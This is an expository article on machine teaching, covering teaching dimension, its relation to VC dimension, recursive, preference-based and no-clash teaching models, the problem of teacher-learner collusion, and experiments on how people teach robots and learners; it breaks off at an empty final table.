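# Machine teaching: choosing the best lessons for a modeled learner, and what happens when the model is wrong

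## The teaching problem: a teacher, a learner and a target

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose lessons when the teacher knows what the learner should end up with and has some account of how the learner learns. It is the inverse of machine learning, which looks for a model given data. The teacher starts with a target model and looks for data, usually the smallest set, that will lead the learner to that model.

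The learner may be a program or a person. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the example of a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. The geologist knows the right boundaries but cannot transfer them directly to the students, and so must decide which rock samples to show and how few are enough. The same mathematics applies to an attacker who knows how a spam filter updates itself and sends it emails designed to shift its threshold. Formally, the attacker is a teacher and the filter is a student.

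A few terms recur throughout the subject. The *teacher* is whoever chooses the inputs. The *target* is the concept, parameter value or skill that the teacher wants the learner to reach. The *learner model* is the teacher's assumption about how inputs change what the learner believes or can do, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of concepts the learner can entertain in the first place. As examples come in, some of those concepts clash with them. The ones that still fit every example so far make up the *version space*:

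VS(D) = { h in H : h(x) = y for every example (x, y) in D }

where H is the hypothesis class and D the examples shown, each an item x with its label y. A *teaching set* is a set of examples that brings a given learner to the target. For a learner that does nothing except discard contradicted hypotheses, that means shrinking the version space until only the target remains.

Theories of teaching differ in how much the teacher must know. In *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, Zhu (2013) calls the teacher "almost omnipotent" because it knows the target, the hypothesis class, and how the learner would respond to any data. Zhu acknowledges in a footnote that this is a strong assumption. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, require less. Their teacher knows the hypothesis class and can assume that the learner never holds a belief that contradicts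 an example, but it doesn't know which algorithm the learner runs.

### One cut-off, three ways to find it

Suppose 1,000 points lie in a row, numbered from left to right. Every point up to some cut-off is labeled "no" and every point after it is labeled "yes". The learner knows this rule and knows that the cut-off falls in one of the 999 gaps between neighboring points, so the hypothesis class has 999 members. The true cut-off in this example lies between points 700 and 701.

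Random examples are the slowest way to find the cut-off. The learner sees correctly labeled points and can conclude only that the cut-off lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" so far. After n random draws, the points are about 1/n of the line apart on average, which is roughly the remaining uncertainty. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many examples, and reducing it to a thousandth of the line takes on the order of 1,000. To be certain, the learner needs even more examples, because it must see both points 700 and 701. If the same point can be drawn twice, it takes 500 draws on average for one of them to appear and another 1,000 for the other.

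In *active learning* the learner picks a point and asks for its label. The best policy is to ask about the middle of the remaining range. If the cut-off is after 700, the learner asks about 500, 750, 625, 687, 718, 702, 694, 698, 700 and 701. This cuts the remaining hypotheses from 999 to 500, 250, 125, 63, 31, 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Ten answers identify the cut-off, and each further factor of ten in precision takes only three or four more. This is still the textbook case for letting learners ask questions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses it to show that the number of random examples needed grows as 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error, while the number of questions grows only as log(1/ε).

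A teacher shows point 700 with the label "no" and point 701 with the label "yes". The first example rules out every gap to the left of 700, and the second rules out every gap to the right of 701, so the only remaining hypothesis is the gap between 700 and 701.

| Uncertainty the learner may keep | Random examples | Learner's questions | Taught examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points in 1,000 | about 10 | 4 | 2 |
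| 10 points in 1,000 | about 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 point in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 point in 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 |

These counts are for ideal learners, and people benefit much less from choosing their own examples. In *Human Active Learning*, Castro, Kalish and colleagues gave 33 students a version of the cut-off task with alien eggs, which ranged from spiky (mostly snakes) to smooth (mostly birds). Thirteen students saw eggs picked at random, and fourteen chose which egg to hatch next. When the labels were reliable, the students who chose did clearly better, but their error shrank by only about 3 percent per question, compared with a theoretical guarantee of about 29 percent for a good algorithm. When 40 percent of the labels were wrong, choosing brought no visible advantage.

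### Where the saving comes from

The learner spends the first eight of the ten questions above searching, and the last two are about points 700 and 701, the teacher's two examples. Every learner needs both points to be certain of this target, because only the label of 700 rules out the next gap to the left and only the label of 701 rules out the next gap to the right. An active learner has to explore to find the boundary, as Zhu notes, while a teacher who already knows it can guide the learner by giving these two examples immediately.

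The best possible teacher never needs more examples than the best possible questioning learner. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*. Once a questioning learner has heard enough answers to identify the target, its questions and their answers form a teaching set, so a teacher could have presented that set or a smaller one.

The rest of the reduction in examples comes from the learner. The lesson labels two of the 1,000 points, and it works only because the learner infers the other 998 labels, reasoning, for instance, that a "no" at 700 means a "no" at every point below it. A learner that thought any pattern of labels possible would have to see all 1,000. A learner that could not tell point 700 from point 701 would also learn little from the two labels. Zhu and colleagues compare teaching to sending a message in code. The target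 is the message, the teaching set is the coded text, and the learning algorithm is a decoder that the teacher cannot change.

Knowing the answer does not by itself make someone a good teacher. Suh and colleagues had people recruited online teach a robot assistant the highest price they would pay for a car, $19,000, on a scale from $10,000 to $30,000. The ideal lesson is that $19,000 is acceptable and $19,001 is not. A robot that asks its own questions, halving the range each time, needs 14 answers. Of 38 people who could teach however they liked, 12 gave the ideal pair, 11 gave more examples than necessary, and 15 stopped before they had given enough examples to determine the price. Participants knew the target, and the instructions told them what kind of rule the robot was learning, but some still believed the rule had a minimum price as well as a maximum, and taught accordingly.

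The counts in this experiment can mislead, because two well-chosen examples are little work for the learner but may take a person some effort to find. In a harder version with a true price range, people answered the robot's questions at about 17 a minute but thought up their own examples at fewer than 3 a minute. Both methods took about a minute overall.

### Why the teacher may not simply give the answer

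If the teacher can simply tell the learner that the cut-off comes after point 700, that is usually the right thing to do, and there is no teaching problem left to solve. The theory is for cases where telling is impossible or not enough. Many learning programs accept only labeled examples. The geologist's students could memorize a definition and still misjudge the rock in front of them. Sometimes the teacher can't put the target into words. Zhu and colleagues describe a person who knows exactly which information to pull out of web pages, and can point to good examples of it, but could never write down the model that a machine would need. For these reasons, Zhu requires the teacher to communicate only through examples.

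That condition is too weak, because the teacher and learner can agree beforehand on a code in which the choice of example gives away the answer. If they agree that showing point k means "the cut-off comes right after k", one example is enough and its label is irrelevant. The same trick works for concepts other than cut-offs on a line. *Matching based Parameters* (Simon and Telle, 2026) describes numbering the concepts and the examples, then teaching the i-th concept with the i-th example. If there are at least as many examples as concepts, every concept needs exactly one example, so the count no longer shows which concepts are hard to teach.

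In *Teachability in Computational Learning*, Shinohara and Miyano (1990) first asked for which classes at least one learner could identify every concept from a modest number of well-chosen examples. By that standard, a class is learnable with a teacher's help exactly when it is learnable from random examples, which, they remark, makes teachers in some sense worthless. In their proof, the teacher passes the answer in code, using two distinct examples as 0 and 1 to spell out the concept's number in binary. So they changed the question to require that the chosen examples work for *every* learner that stays consistent with those examples.

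Goldman and Kearns independently arrived at the same remedy, which is to count a lesson only if it leads every consistent learner to the target, including one that has no private agreement with the teacher. The pair 700 and 701 meets this requirement, but the one-example code doesn't, because a consistent learner that sees only "700: no" still has 300 gaps to choose from.

Researchers disagree about whether the rule bans the right things. Simon and Telle note recent papers arguing that the ban is not natural in some applications. Real learners do read meaning into the choice of examples, even without any prior agreement. In the study by Castro and colleagues, a third group of six students watched eggs picked by an active-learning algorithm. Nearly all of them noticed that the eggs were closing in on the boundary, and placed their guess at or near the latest egg. They did well, especially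 when the labels were unreliable. The researchers doubted that the students had learned the boundary and suspected that they had learned to trust the computer.

### Origins

The idea of machine teaching predates the term. In *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction* (1972), the psychologist Richard Atkinson listed four things needed to derive an optimal lesson: a model of the learning process, a list of the actions open to the instructor, a stated objective, and a scale for costs and payoffs. These four make teaching a special case of control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a goal, with the student as the system. Engineers and economists had mostly applied control theory to machines and industries.

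In *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (Atkinson, 1972), 120 Stanford undergraduates who knew no German studied 84 German words for about two hours and took a test a week later. Students who practiced the words in random order got 38 percent right, and students who chose each word themselves got 58 percent. A third group, for whom a computer chose the words, got 79 percent. The computer estimated whether the student did not know each word, knew it for the moment or knew it lastingly, and then chose the word most likely to move into lasting memory. A fourth group used a version of the system that treated all words as equally hard, and got 54 percent, no better than the students who chose their own words. The full version used 420 estimated parameters, five for each word, so its advantage over self-direction seems to have come from the detail of the learner model. Atkinson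 still called the existing models "totally inadequate" as accounts of human memory, but argued that a model need only capture the part of learning that the task involves.

Computer scientists came to the problem through programs that learned from examples. *The Other Side of the Coin* (1988), a report from the University of Calgary, observed that such programs generally needed a teacher who knew some of their internal workings, because their search was hopeless without well-chosen examples. Within three years, Shinohara and Miyano in Japan and Goldman and Kearns in the United States had turned teaching into a mathematical question about how many examples it requires. Goldman and Kearns called their measure the teaching dimension.

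In the 2000s cognitive scientists asked which examples people find representative of a concept, and then how human teachers choose examples and what learners infer from the choice. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths study "pedagogical situations", in which a person who knows a concept picks the examples. A preliminary version of their work appeared in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 2008 meeting.

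Xiaojin Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, combined these lines of work. His slides *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) open with the example of the cut-off on a line, under the heading "Teaching needs a different theory". His 2013 paper replaced counting examples with a general optimization that weighs how far the learner ends up from the target against the effort of the lesson. It recovered Goldman and Kearns's measure as a special case. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) presented the field as the inverse of machine learning and proposed education as its most promising use.

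## Teaching dimension: the fewest examples that identify a concept

The *teaching dimension* of a hypothesis class is the number of examples that a perfect teacher needs for the hardest concept in the class. To find it, take one concept c in a class C and look at all the sets of labeled examples that fit c and no other concept in C. The size of the smallest such set is the teaching dimension of c. The largest of these values over all concepts is the teaching dimension of C:

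TD(c, C) = min { |T| : c is the only concept in C consistent with T }

TD(C) = max { TD(c, C) : c in C }

In the cut-off example, nearly every target needs two examples. The first and last gaps need only one each, but the teaching dimension is the maximum over all targets, so it is 2.

Goldman and Kearns gave this definition in a paper that reached a journal in 1995. In a 1991 journal paper, Shinohara and Miyano called a teaching set a "key" and asked the coarser question of whether the size of the smallest keys grows at most polynomially with the length of the items' descriptions. Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues studied the same quantity for single concepts in *On Exact Specification by Examples* (1992), calling it the "specification number".

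Suppose the target is a rectangular block of cells on a 20-by-20 grid, and the learner knows only that it is some rectangle. There are 44,100 possibilities, but Goldman and Kearns's lesson identifies the target with six examples. Two opposite corners of the block, labeled "yes", show that the rectangle is at least that big. Four cells just outside it, one beyond each side, labeled "no", show that it is no bigger. If the block doesn't touch the edges of the grid, fewer than six examples are not enough, because each "no" can rule out a larger rectangle in only one direction.

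### Why "none of them" is the hardest lesson

If a learner knows that at most one of n points is a "yes", the class has n + 1 concepts. There is one for each point, plus the empty concept, in which every label is "no".

The teacher can identify any one-point concept with a single example, the point labeled "yes", which rules out every other concept in the class. For the empty concept, every example is labeled "no", and a "no" at point 37 rules out only the concept "just point 37". With 100 points, even after 99 examples, the concept could still be the one containing only the last point. The empty concept therefore needs all n examples, so the teaching dimension of the class is n.

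No class of n + 1 concepts can have a higher teaching dimension, because the target differs from each of the n wrong concepts on at least one example, so one example per wrong concept is always enough. Goldman and Kearns also prove that if a class's teaching dimension is one less than its number of concepts, removing a single concept lowers it to 1. In this class, that concept is the empty one.

Likewise, the teaching dimension for rectangles rises from 6 to 400 if the learner also considers it possible that there is no rectangle, since a one-cell rectangle could be in any cell the teacher has not shown.

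Goldman and Kearns concede that this is an undesirable feature of their model, because such concepts seem easy to teach. A person would say "none of them", or show a few points and expect the learner to infer the rest. Their model doesn't let the teacher rely on that inference, because a lesson must work for every consistent learner. If the teacher can say a little more than labels, Goldman and Kearns suggest teaching a neighboring concept first and then listing the points where the target differs. For example, the teacher can teach "none of them" by first teaching the concept that contains only point 37 and then correcting the label of that point, which takes two steps instead of 100.

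### VC dimension measures something else

The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is the standard measure of how many random examples a learner needs. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points "yes" or "no", some concept in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

In the one-point class, any single point can be a "yes" or a "no", so the class shatters it. No concept in the class has two "yes" points, so the class shatters no pair. The VC dimension is therefore 1 however large n is, while the teaching dimension is n.

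A class can be easy to learn from random examples yet hard for an expert to teach. Shinohara and Miyano, who built a similar class, remarked that natural examples were more valuable there than any polynomial number chosen by a teacher. This can happen because VC dimension and teaching dimension use different standards of success. VC dimension governs learning that is approximately right with high probability. Suppose the truth is "none" and the learner believes "just point 37". If all 100 points come up equally often, the learner is wrong 1 percent of the time, which may be good enough. If point 37 comes up more often than that, a random example will soon correct the mistake. Teaching dimension requires the learner to be right about every point, including points it may never meet.

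The gap can also run the other way. Goldman and Kearns give each concept a point of its own, as a kind of name tag, and add a few points that spell out the concept's number in binary. With four concepts, the class looks like this:

| Concept | Tag 0 | Tag 1 | Tag 2 | Tag 3 | First bit | Second bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
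| 2 | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

One example teaches any of these concepts, because each concept is the only one that labels its tag "yes". The two bit columns contain all four possible labelings, so the VC dimension is 2. With 1,024 concepts and ten bit columns, the VC dimension is 10 and the teaching dimension is still 1. The VC dimension can't exceed the teaching dimension by more than this in a class of the same size, because shattering d points takes at least 2^d concepts.

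So neither number bounds the other in general. If the size of the class enters the formula too, there is a bound:

TD(C) ≤ VC(C) + |C| − 2^VC(C)

The teacher first shows a shattered set of points. Their labels rule out all but one of some group of 2^VC(C) concepts, and one further example rules out each remaining wrong concept. For the one-point class, the bound gives 1 + (n + 1) − 2 = n, which is exactly the teaching dimension. For most large classes, the bound is too loose to be useful.

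*Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) notes that in an infinite class, even one of VC dimension 1, there may be no finite teaching set for any concept. The cut-off rule has this problem if the points fill a continuous line, because another cut-off always fits between any "no" and any "yes". Two examples can bring the learner as close to the target as the teacher likes, but no finite lesson identifies it exactly. Goldman and Kearns proposed a variant of their measure for such situations, in which a lesson only has to rule out the concepts that are badly wrong.

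VC dimension seems to limit how many examples a teacher needs when the learner expects helpful teaching. Liu and Li (2026) give a proof for one model of such learners, covering all finite concept classes, in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*. However, *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026), posted some months later, describes the general question as open.

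### Finding the smallest teaching set

To find the shortest lesson, the teacher can list every wrong concept and note which ones each point's true label rules out. The teacher then picks the fewest points that together rule out the whole list. This is the classic *set cover problem*, where the objects to cover are the wrong concepts and each point stands for the set of concepts its label rules out.

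Suppose there are six wrong concepts and four points:

| Point | Wrong concepts that its label rules out |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| D | 1, 4 |

The smallest teaching set is A and B. A natural shortcut, the *greedy method*, repeatedly chooses the point that rules out the most remaining concepts. It starts with C, which rules out four, and then needs both A and B to rule out concepts 3 and 6, so it uses three examples instead of two.

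Goldman and Kearns proved that the two problems are equivalent, and Shinohara and Miyano independently proved that finding a smallest key is NP-complete. A fast method for all cases would therefore also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The problem stays hard even if every point is a "yes" for at most three concepts.

The greedy method is fast, and with m wrong concepts to rule out, it uses at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m times the minimum number of examples. This factor is roughly the natural logarithm of m plus 0.58. For a class of 1,000 concepts, the greedy lesson is at most about 7.5 times as long as the shortest possible one. For set cover in general, no fast method can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

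These results assume that somebody has written out the whole class as a list, which is often impossible. With 50 yes/no features, there are 2^50 rules of the form "all of these features must be present". But the teacher can choose examples from the structure of the rules, without a list. If the rule requires three particular features, Goldman and Kearns's teacher shows one item that has only those three, labeled "yes", which means the other 47 aren't required. Three more items, each missing just one of the required features and labeled "no", show that all three are needed. These four examples identify the rule, and working them out takes almost no time.

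Goldman and Kearns asked whether any natural class with short descriptions lacks a fast way to compute the best lesson. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, found one. Computing the best lesson is NP-hard for rules that label an item "yes" only when it passes two weighted-score tests. A class that is easy to teach can also be hard to learn. Shinohara and Miyano studied rules that label an item "yes" when it has at least a threshold number of features from a chosen group. For n features, their teacher can quickly construct a lesson of at most 2n examples. Yet under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm learns these rules from random examples.

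### The average concept is often easy

Because the teaching dimension is a maximum, a single hard-to-teach concept sets the value for the whole class. Lee, Servedio and Wan point out in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case* that many interesting classes contain the empty concept and all the one-point concepts. The teaching dimension of every such class equals the total number of possible items, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

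An alternative is the *average teaching dimension*, the mean size of the smallest teaching set across all concepts in the class. For the one-point class with 100 points, 100 concepts need one example each and the other needs 100, so the average is 200/101, or just under 2. For the rectangles on the 20-by-20 grid, allowing an empty rectangle raises the worst case to 400 but leaves the average at about 6 or less. Averaging also restores some of the link with VC dimension. According to Lee and colleagues, Kuhlmann showed in 1999 that finite classes of VC dimension 1 have an average teaching dimension below a fixed constant.

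Lee and colleagues' own results concern DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas, which are rules with several alternatives, such as "refer the patient if they have A and B, or if they have C, D and E". Balbach (2005), in *Teaching Classes with High Teaching Dimension Using Few Examples*, had already shown that for rules with at most two alternatives, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case, but only linearly on average. Lee and colleagues extended this result to rules with many alternatives.

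For a learner who knows that there are 210 features, that the rule has at most four alternatives, and that it never requires a feature to be absent, their bounds put the worst case at 343,000 examples or more and the average at 860 or fewer. The hard target has only three alternatives, each requiring its own group of 70 features. Those three are easy to teach, but to rule out a fourth, the teacher must present every item that lacks exactly one feature from each group, which takes 70 × 70 × 70 = 343,000 examples. As with the empty concept, the teacher has to prove that something is absent. Most rules in the class avoid this problem because they use all four alternatives, so a learner who has seen four knows there are no others.

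Some classes need many examples per concept even on average. Kushilevitz, Linial and colleagues (1996) proved in *Witness sets for families of binary vectors* that the average is at most on the order of the square root of the number of concepts, and that some classes reach this bound. For a million concepts, the bound is on the order of a thousand examples.

The average can also mislead because it treats all concepts as equally likely targets. A teacher's targets may well include the special ones. If "none of them" is the target half the time, the expected lesson for the 100-point class has about 50 examples, compared with the average of 2.

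### Do people teach this way?

In this theory, the best way to teach a cut-off on a line is to show the two items closest to the boundary, one on each side. In *curriculum learning*, a different tradition, the teacher starts with clear cases and works toward ambiguous ones. Some evidence suggests that this helps human learners. In one study, Japanese listeners learned to tell English "r" and "l" apart better when they heard exaggerated versions first.

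In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) tested the two recommendations against each other by asking 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of everyday objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then left the room, supposedly so that the robot could study the arrangement. When they returned, they taught the robot by holding up cards one at a time and saying the label, using as few of the 29 available cards as they thought necessary. About half could explain themselves freely, and the others could say only the label. The robot learned nothing and only followed movement with its gaze, so that every teacher had the same experience.

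Nobody started at or near the boundary. Twenty people began with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with something else. When asked why, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples. The average lesson had about eight cards, four times the theoretical minimum, and the longest had 15.

Khan and colleagues sorted the lessons into three strategies. Fourteen people began with objects near the two extremes and worked inward. Another 14 went along the line from one end toward the other. Three showed only graspable objects. The sorting was rough because it depended mainly on whether the first two cards had different labels, and the researchers reassigned two people by hand. All three people who showed only graspable objects were in the group that could speak freely, and Khan and colleagues treat this as a significant effect of the condition. This is weak evidence,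 since chance alone would put all three in that group about one time in eight.

To explain why people start from the extremes, Khan and colleagues suggest that a photograph has many features besides graspability. A squirrel is also brown, furry and hard to catch, and the robot might latch onto any of these. They model a learner who considers cut-off rules on any one of d features, and who picks at random among the rules that fit the examples so far. All features run from 0 to 1 and the true cut-off is at 1/2 on the relevant one. The teacher shows one "yes" and one "no", with a gap of w between them on the relevant feature, centered on the boundary. On the other features, the two items differ by random amounts that add up to c. The learner's expected error is then

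R = (w²/2 + c) / (2(w + c))

and the gap that makes it smallest is w = √(c² + 2c) − c.

If graspability is the only feature, c is 0 and the best gap is 0, so the teacher should start right at the boundary. With ten features, c averages 3 and the best gap is 0.87, nearly the full length of the line. The boundary pair does badly here because it eliminates almost every rule about graspability, while many rules about color and fur still fit. A learner who picks one of those will be wrong half the time. With a wide gap, many roughly correct rules also fit, and the expected error falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

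More examples gradually eliminate the irrelevant rules, since random values on a feature like color are unlikely to keep separating the "yes" items from the "no" items. The teacher can then afford to close in. With ten features and equal numbers of each label, typical values are:

| Examples, including the new pair | Size of the irrelevant part, c | Best gap for the new pair, w |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.87 |
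| 4 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

This resembles what the people who started from the extremes did. The match is loose because the predicted curve depends on d, the number of features the teachers had in mind, which nobody knows. The model also doesn't explain the behavior of the 14 people who went along the line. And it applies only if the teacher ignores the irrelevant features. As Zhu later noted, a teacher who paid attention to them would need only two examples, which lie just on either side of the boundary and are otherwise alike. The model also changes the teacher's goal from identifying the concept by the end to minimizing errors after each step, which is sensible if the lesson might stop early.

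The account makes a testable prediction that people should start at the boundary when there is only one feature to notice. Zhu's 2012 slides report a follow-up with lines, where the model has a single feature. In it, 56 percent of teachers started at the boundary, up from none out of 31, but a large minority still started elsewhere. The car-price study, another task with a single number to learn, had a similarly mixed result.

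When a category has no simple boundary, people seem instead to choose examples that are typical of the category and different from one another. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compared people's choices of teaching examples with several formal criteria and found that a mix of these two described the choices best. The balance between the two shifted with the constraints on the teacher's resources.

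People can teach better with guidance. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz found that people who taught a robot without guidance fell short of the optimal strategy in several ways. In a second experiment, they tried to get people to use that strategy, and those who did taught much faster.

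## Learners that expect a helpful teacher, and the problem of collusion

Teaching "none of them" takes n examples because the learner infers nothing from the teacher's choice of examples. If the learner knows that the teacher wants to keep the lesson short, one example can be enough. Suppose there are 100 points and the teacher shows point 37 with the label "no". The learner can conclude that no point is a "yes", because the teacher would have shown a "yes" if there were one. Zilles, Lange and colleagues use this example in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (2011) to argue that the teaching dimension doesn't always capture what people mean by cooperation.

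In their other example, the reader is the learner. Items have four features, each 0 or 1, and a rule fixes some of the features and ignores the rest. The teacher shows 0100 and 0111, both labeled "yes". Most people would presumably guess that the rule requires a 0 in the first place and a 1 in the second. Other rules fit too, including one that accepts everything, but a helpful teacher would have varied any feature that didn't matter. Two such examples can teach any rule of this kind, however many features there are. If the learner expects no help and considers it possible that no item is a "yes", teaching it that none is requires showing all 2^m possible items, where m is the number of features.

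Balbach had earlier proposed a learner that reasons only from the number of examples, discarding any concept that needs fewer examples than it has seen. A teacher can then teach "none of them" with two "no" labels, because a concept containing a single point would have needed only one example. Cognitive scientists use probabilities to model the same kind of mutual expectation, as a later section describes.

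### Teaching the easiest concepts first

Zilles and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure that works for any finite class:

1. Find the smallest teaching set for each concept in the class.
2. Note the size of the smallest of these sets, and remove every concept that has a teaching set of that size.
3. Repeat with the concepts that remain, until none are left.

The *recursive teaching dimension*, or RTD, is the largest size noted along the way. In symbols, with C₁ = C:

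dᵢ = min { TD(c, Cᵢ) : c in Cᵢ }

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ without the concepts for which TD(c, Cᵢ) = dᵢ

RTD(C) = max dᵢ

In the one-point class, each one-point concept needs one example in the first round and the empty concept needs n. The procedure then removes the one-point concepts, and the empty concept, now the only one left, needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1.

The learner also knows the procedure. Among the concepts that fit the lesson, it picks the one that the procedure removes last. If the teacher shows "37: no", the learner picks the empty concept.

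The saving is just as large for rectangles on the 20-by-20 grid. If the learner allows for there being no rectangle, the teaching dimension is 400, but the recursive teaching dimension is only 2. In the first round, two opposite corners identify the rectangle that fills the whole grid, and every other concept needs at least three examples. Once the full grid is removed, two opposite corners also identify each rectangle that is one row or one column smaller, and the same process repeats for smaller rectangles. The learner can therefore assume the smallest rectangle that contains the corners, because the teacher would have shown corners farther apart for a larger one.

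One example is enough to teach the cut-off among 1,000 points. The procedure removes the outermost gaps first, one from each end in every round. By the time it reaches the gap after point 700, it has already removed all the gaps to the right, and the example "700: no" rules out the ones to the left.

Zilles and colleagues also studied a learner that recognizes a target concept from part of the concept's usual lesson, provided no other concept's lesson contains that part. Removing concepts from a class can make the rest harder to teach to such a learner, but it never raises the recursive teaching dimension.

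### A learner with preferences

In *Preference-based Teaching*, Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017) model a learner that prefers some concepts to others and chooses its favorite among those that fit the examples. A lesson works if the learner prefers the target to every other concept that fits. The *preference-based teaching dimension* is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest concept, under the preference order that makes this number smallest.

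On a finite class this number equals the recursive teaching dimension, because the learner can prefer rules that the procedure removes later. On an infinite class the two can differ. Suppose the points fill a continuous line and each rule has the form "yes from a onward" for some cut-off a. No finite set of examples singles out any cut-off, so the recursive procedure has nothing to remove in its first round, and the recursive teaching dimension is infinite. But a learner that prefers the highest cut-off consistent with the examples needs only one example, the point a with the label "yes".

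This flexibility requires the teacher and learner to agree on more. In recursive teaching, each can work out the order of the concepts alone, as long as both assume the same concept class and expect the other to follow the procedure. In preference-based teaching, the teacher has to know which order the learner uses. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*, a 2019 paper that treats several of these models as special cases of one, makes that assumption explicit.

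### Telling a lesson from a code

A learner that draws inferences from the choice of examples could also read a code, such as one that uses the i-th point to name the i-th concept. Zilles and colleagues give a practical reason to exclude such codes, which is that a human teacher may not represent concepts the way the machine does, so the two might be unable to agree on the numbering. Requiring the lesson to work for every consistent learner excludes codes, but it also excludes every inference described so far in this section.

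Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, proposed a weaker requirement. If the learner reaches the target from the teacher's examples, it must still reach the target when someone adds more correctly labeled examples. Writing T(c) for the lesson for concept c and L(S) for the learner's answer to a set of examples S, the condition is:

L(S) = c whenever S contains T(c) and c is consistent with S

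For example, suppose the teacher and learner agree on a code in which showing point 1 means "the cut-off comes after 700" and showing point 2 means "the cut-off comes after 701". Both points are labelled "no" under either cut-off. If the target is 700, the teacher shows "1: no", and someone may then add the true example "2: no". If the target is 701, the teacher shows "2: no", and someone may add "1: no". The learner ends up with the same two examples in both cases but has to give different answers, so no learner can satisfy the condition with this code.

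The code in which showing point k means "the cut-off comes right after k" meets Goldman and Mathias's condition. The learner can always answer with the highest point labeled "no", and further true examples never change which point that is. This single-example lesson looked like a private agreement under the standard that every consistent learner must understand it. Goldman and Mathias's condition permits it because the label partly identifies the cut-off. For example, labeling point 700 "no" rules out every cut-off to its left.

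### The shortest lessons that the condition allows

In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) asked how short lessons can be under this condition. Two concepts *clash* if each is consistent with the other's lesson. *No-clash teaching* assigns lessons so that no two concepts in the class clash, and the *no-clash teaching dimension* is the smallest possible size of the longest lesson in such an assignment.

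The no-clash rule and Goldman and Mathias's condition allow exactly the same lessons. If two concepts clash, combining their lessons produces a set of examples for which the learner would have to give two answers. If no concepts clash, the learner can look for a concept that fits all the examples and whose lesson is among them, and it will never find more than one, because two such concepts would clash. So no teaching model that meets the condition can use fewer examples than the no-clash teaching dimension.

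It follows that preference-based lessons meet the condition too. If two of them clashed, the learner would have to prefer each concept to the other. For any class, then:

no-clash ≤ preference-based ≤ recursive ≤ teaching dimension

The no-clash value can be surprisingly low. Suppose two points have unrelated labels, so that all four combinations are possible. One example is enough to convey both labels, and there is more than one way to do it:

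| Point 1 | Point 2 | Lesson under convention A | Lesson under convention B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | "1: no" | "2: no" |
| no | yes | "2: yes" | "1: no" |
| yes | yes | "1: yes" | "2: yes" |
| yes | no | "2: no" | "1: yes" |

Under convention A, a learner that sees "1: no" concludes that point 2 is also a "no", because the teacher would have shown point 2 if it were a "yes". The column contains no clashes. By applying this convention to pairs of points, a teacher can convey ten unrelated labels with five examples, while preference-based teaching needs all ten.

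### Does the condition exclude the right things?

The condition suits the way most learners get information, because students also meet examples outside the lesson, and a method that fails when they see one more true example is fragile. Zilles and colleagues describe the underlying idea as a ban on using the absence of examples to encode the target. The learner may still conclude "none of them" from a single "no", because if that is the target, any added "yes" would be false. The condition is also much less restrictive than requiring every consistent learner to succeed. Goldman and Mathias proved that if a fast, deterministic algorithm can identify every concept in a class by asking a rich set of questions about examples, then a teacher with unlimited computing power can teach the class to a fast learner.

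The table above is the best argument against it. The labels are unrelated, so a learner that infers one from the other is only decoding and learns nothing about the subject. *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* (Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) identified the weakness using a similar class of four concepts. The two conventions give the same four lessons different meanings, so a learner that sees "1: no" must already know which convention the teacher follows, and settling that in advance is arguably collusion.

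Fallat and colleagues also show that one example is enough here only if the learner starts without a guess. If it starts with the guess "no, no", it must keep that guess after seeing "1: no" or "2: no", since both agree with it. That leaves only two one-example lessons, "1: yes" and "2: yes", for the other three concepts.

They propose a stricter condition for finite classes, under which no other valid arrangement may use the same collection of lessons. Both conventions fail it. The cut-off code passes because its lessons can be matched to the gaps in only one way. "999: no" fits only the last gap, so "998: no" must belong to the gap before it, and so on. The shortest lessons that meet the stricter condition are the same length as the preference-based ones.

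This stricter version is closer to the ordinary idea of honest teaching, since the collection of lessons alone determines what each lesson means. But it applies only to sets of examples. If the teacher presents examples in sequence, their order can also carry information, and *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* notes that collusion is not well understood in that setting.

The models differ both in what they demand of the learner and in how many examples they need:

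| Model | What teacher and learner must share | "At most one yes" among 100 points | Cut-off on a continuous line | Ten unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
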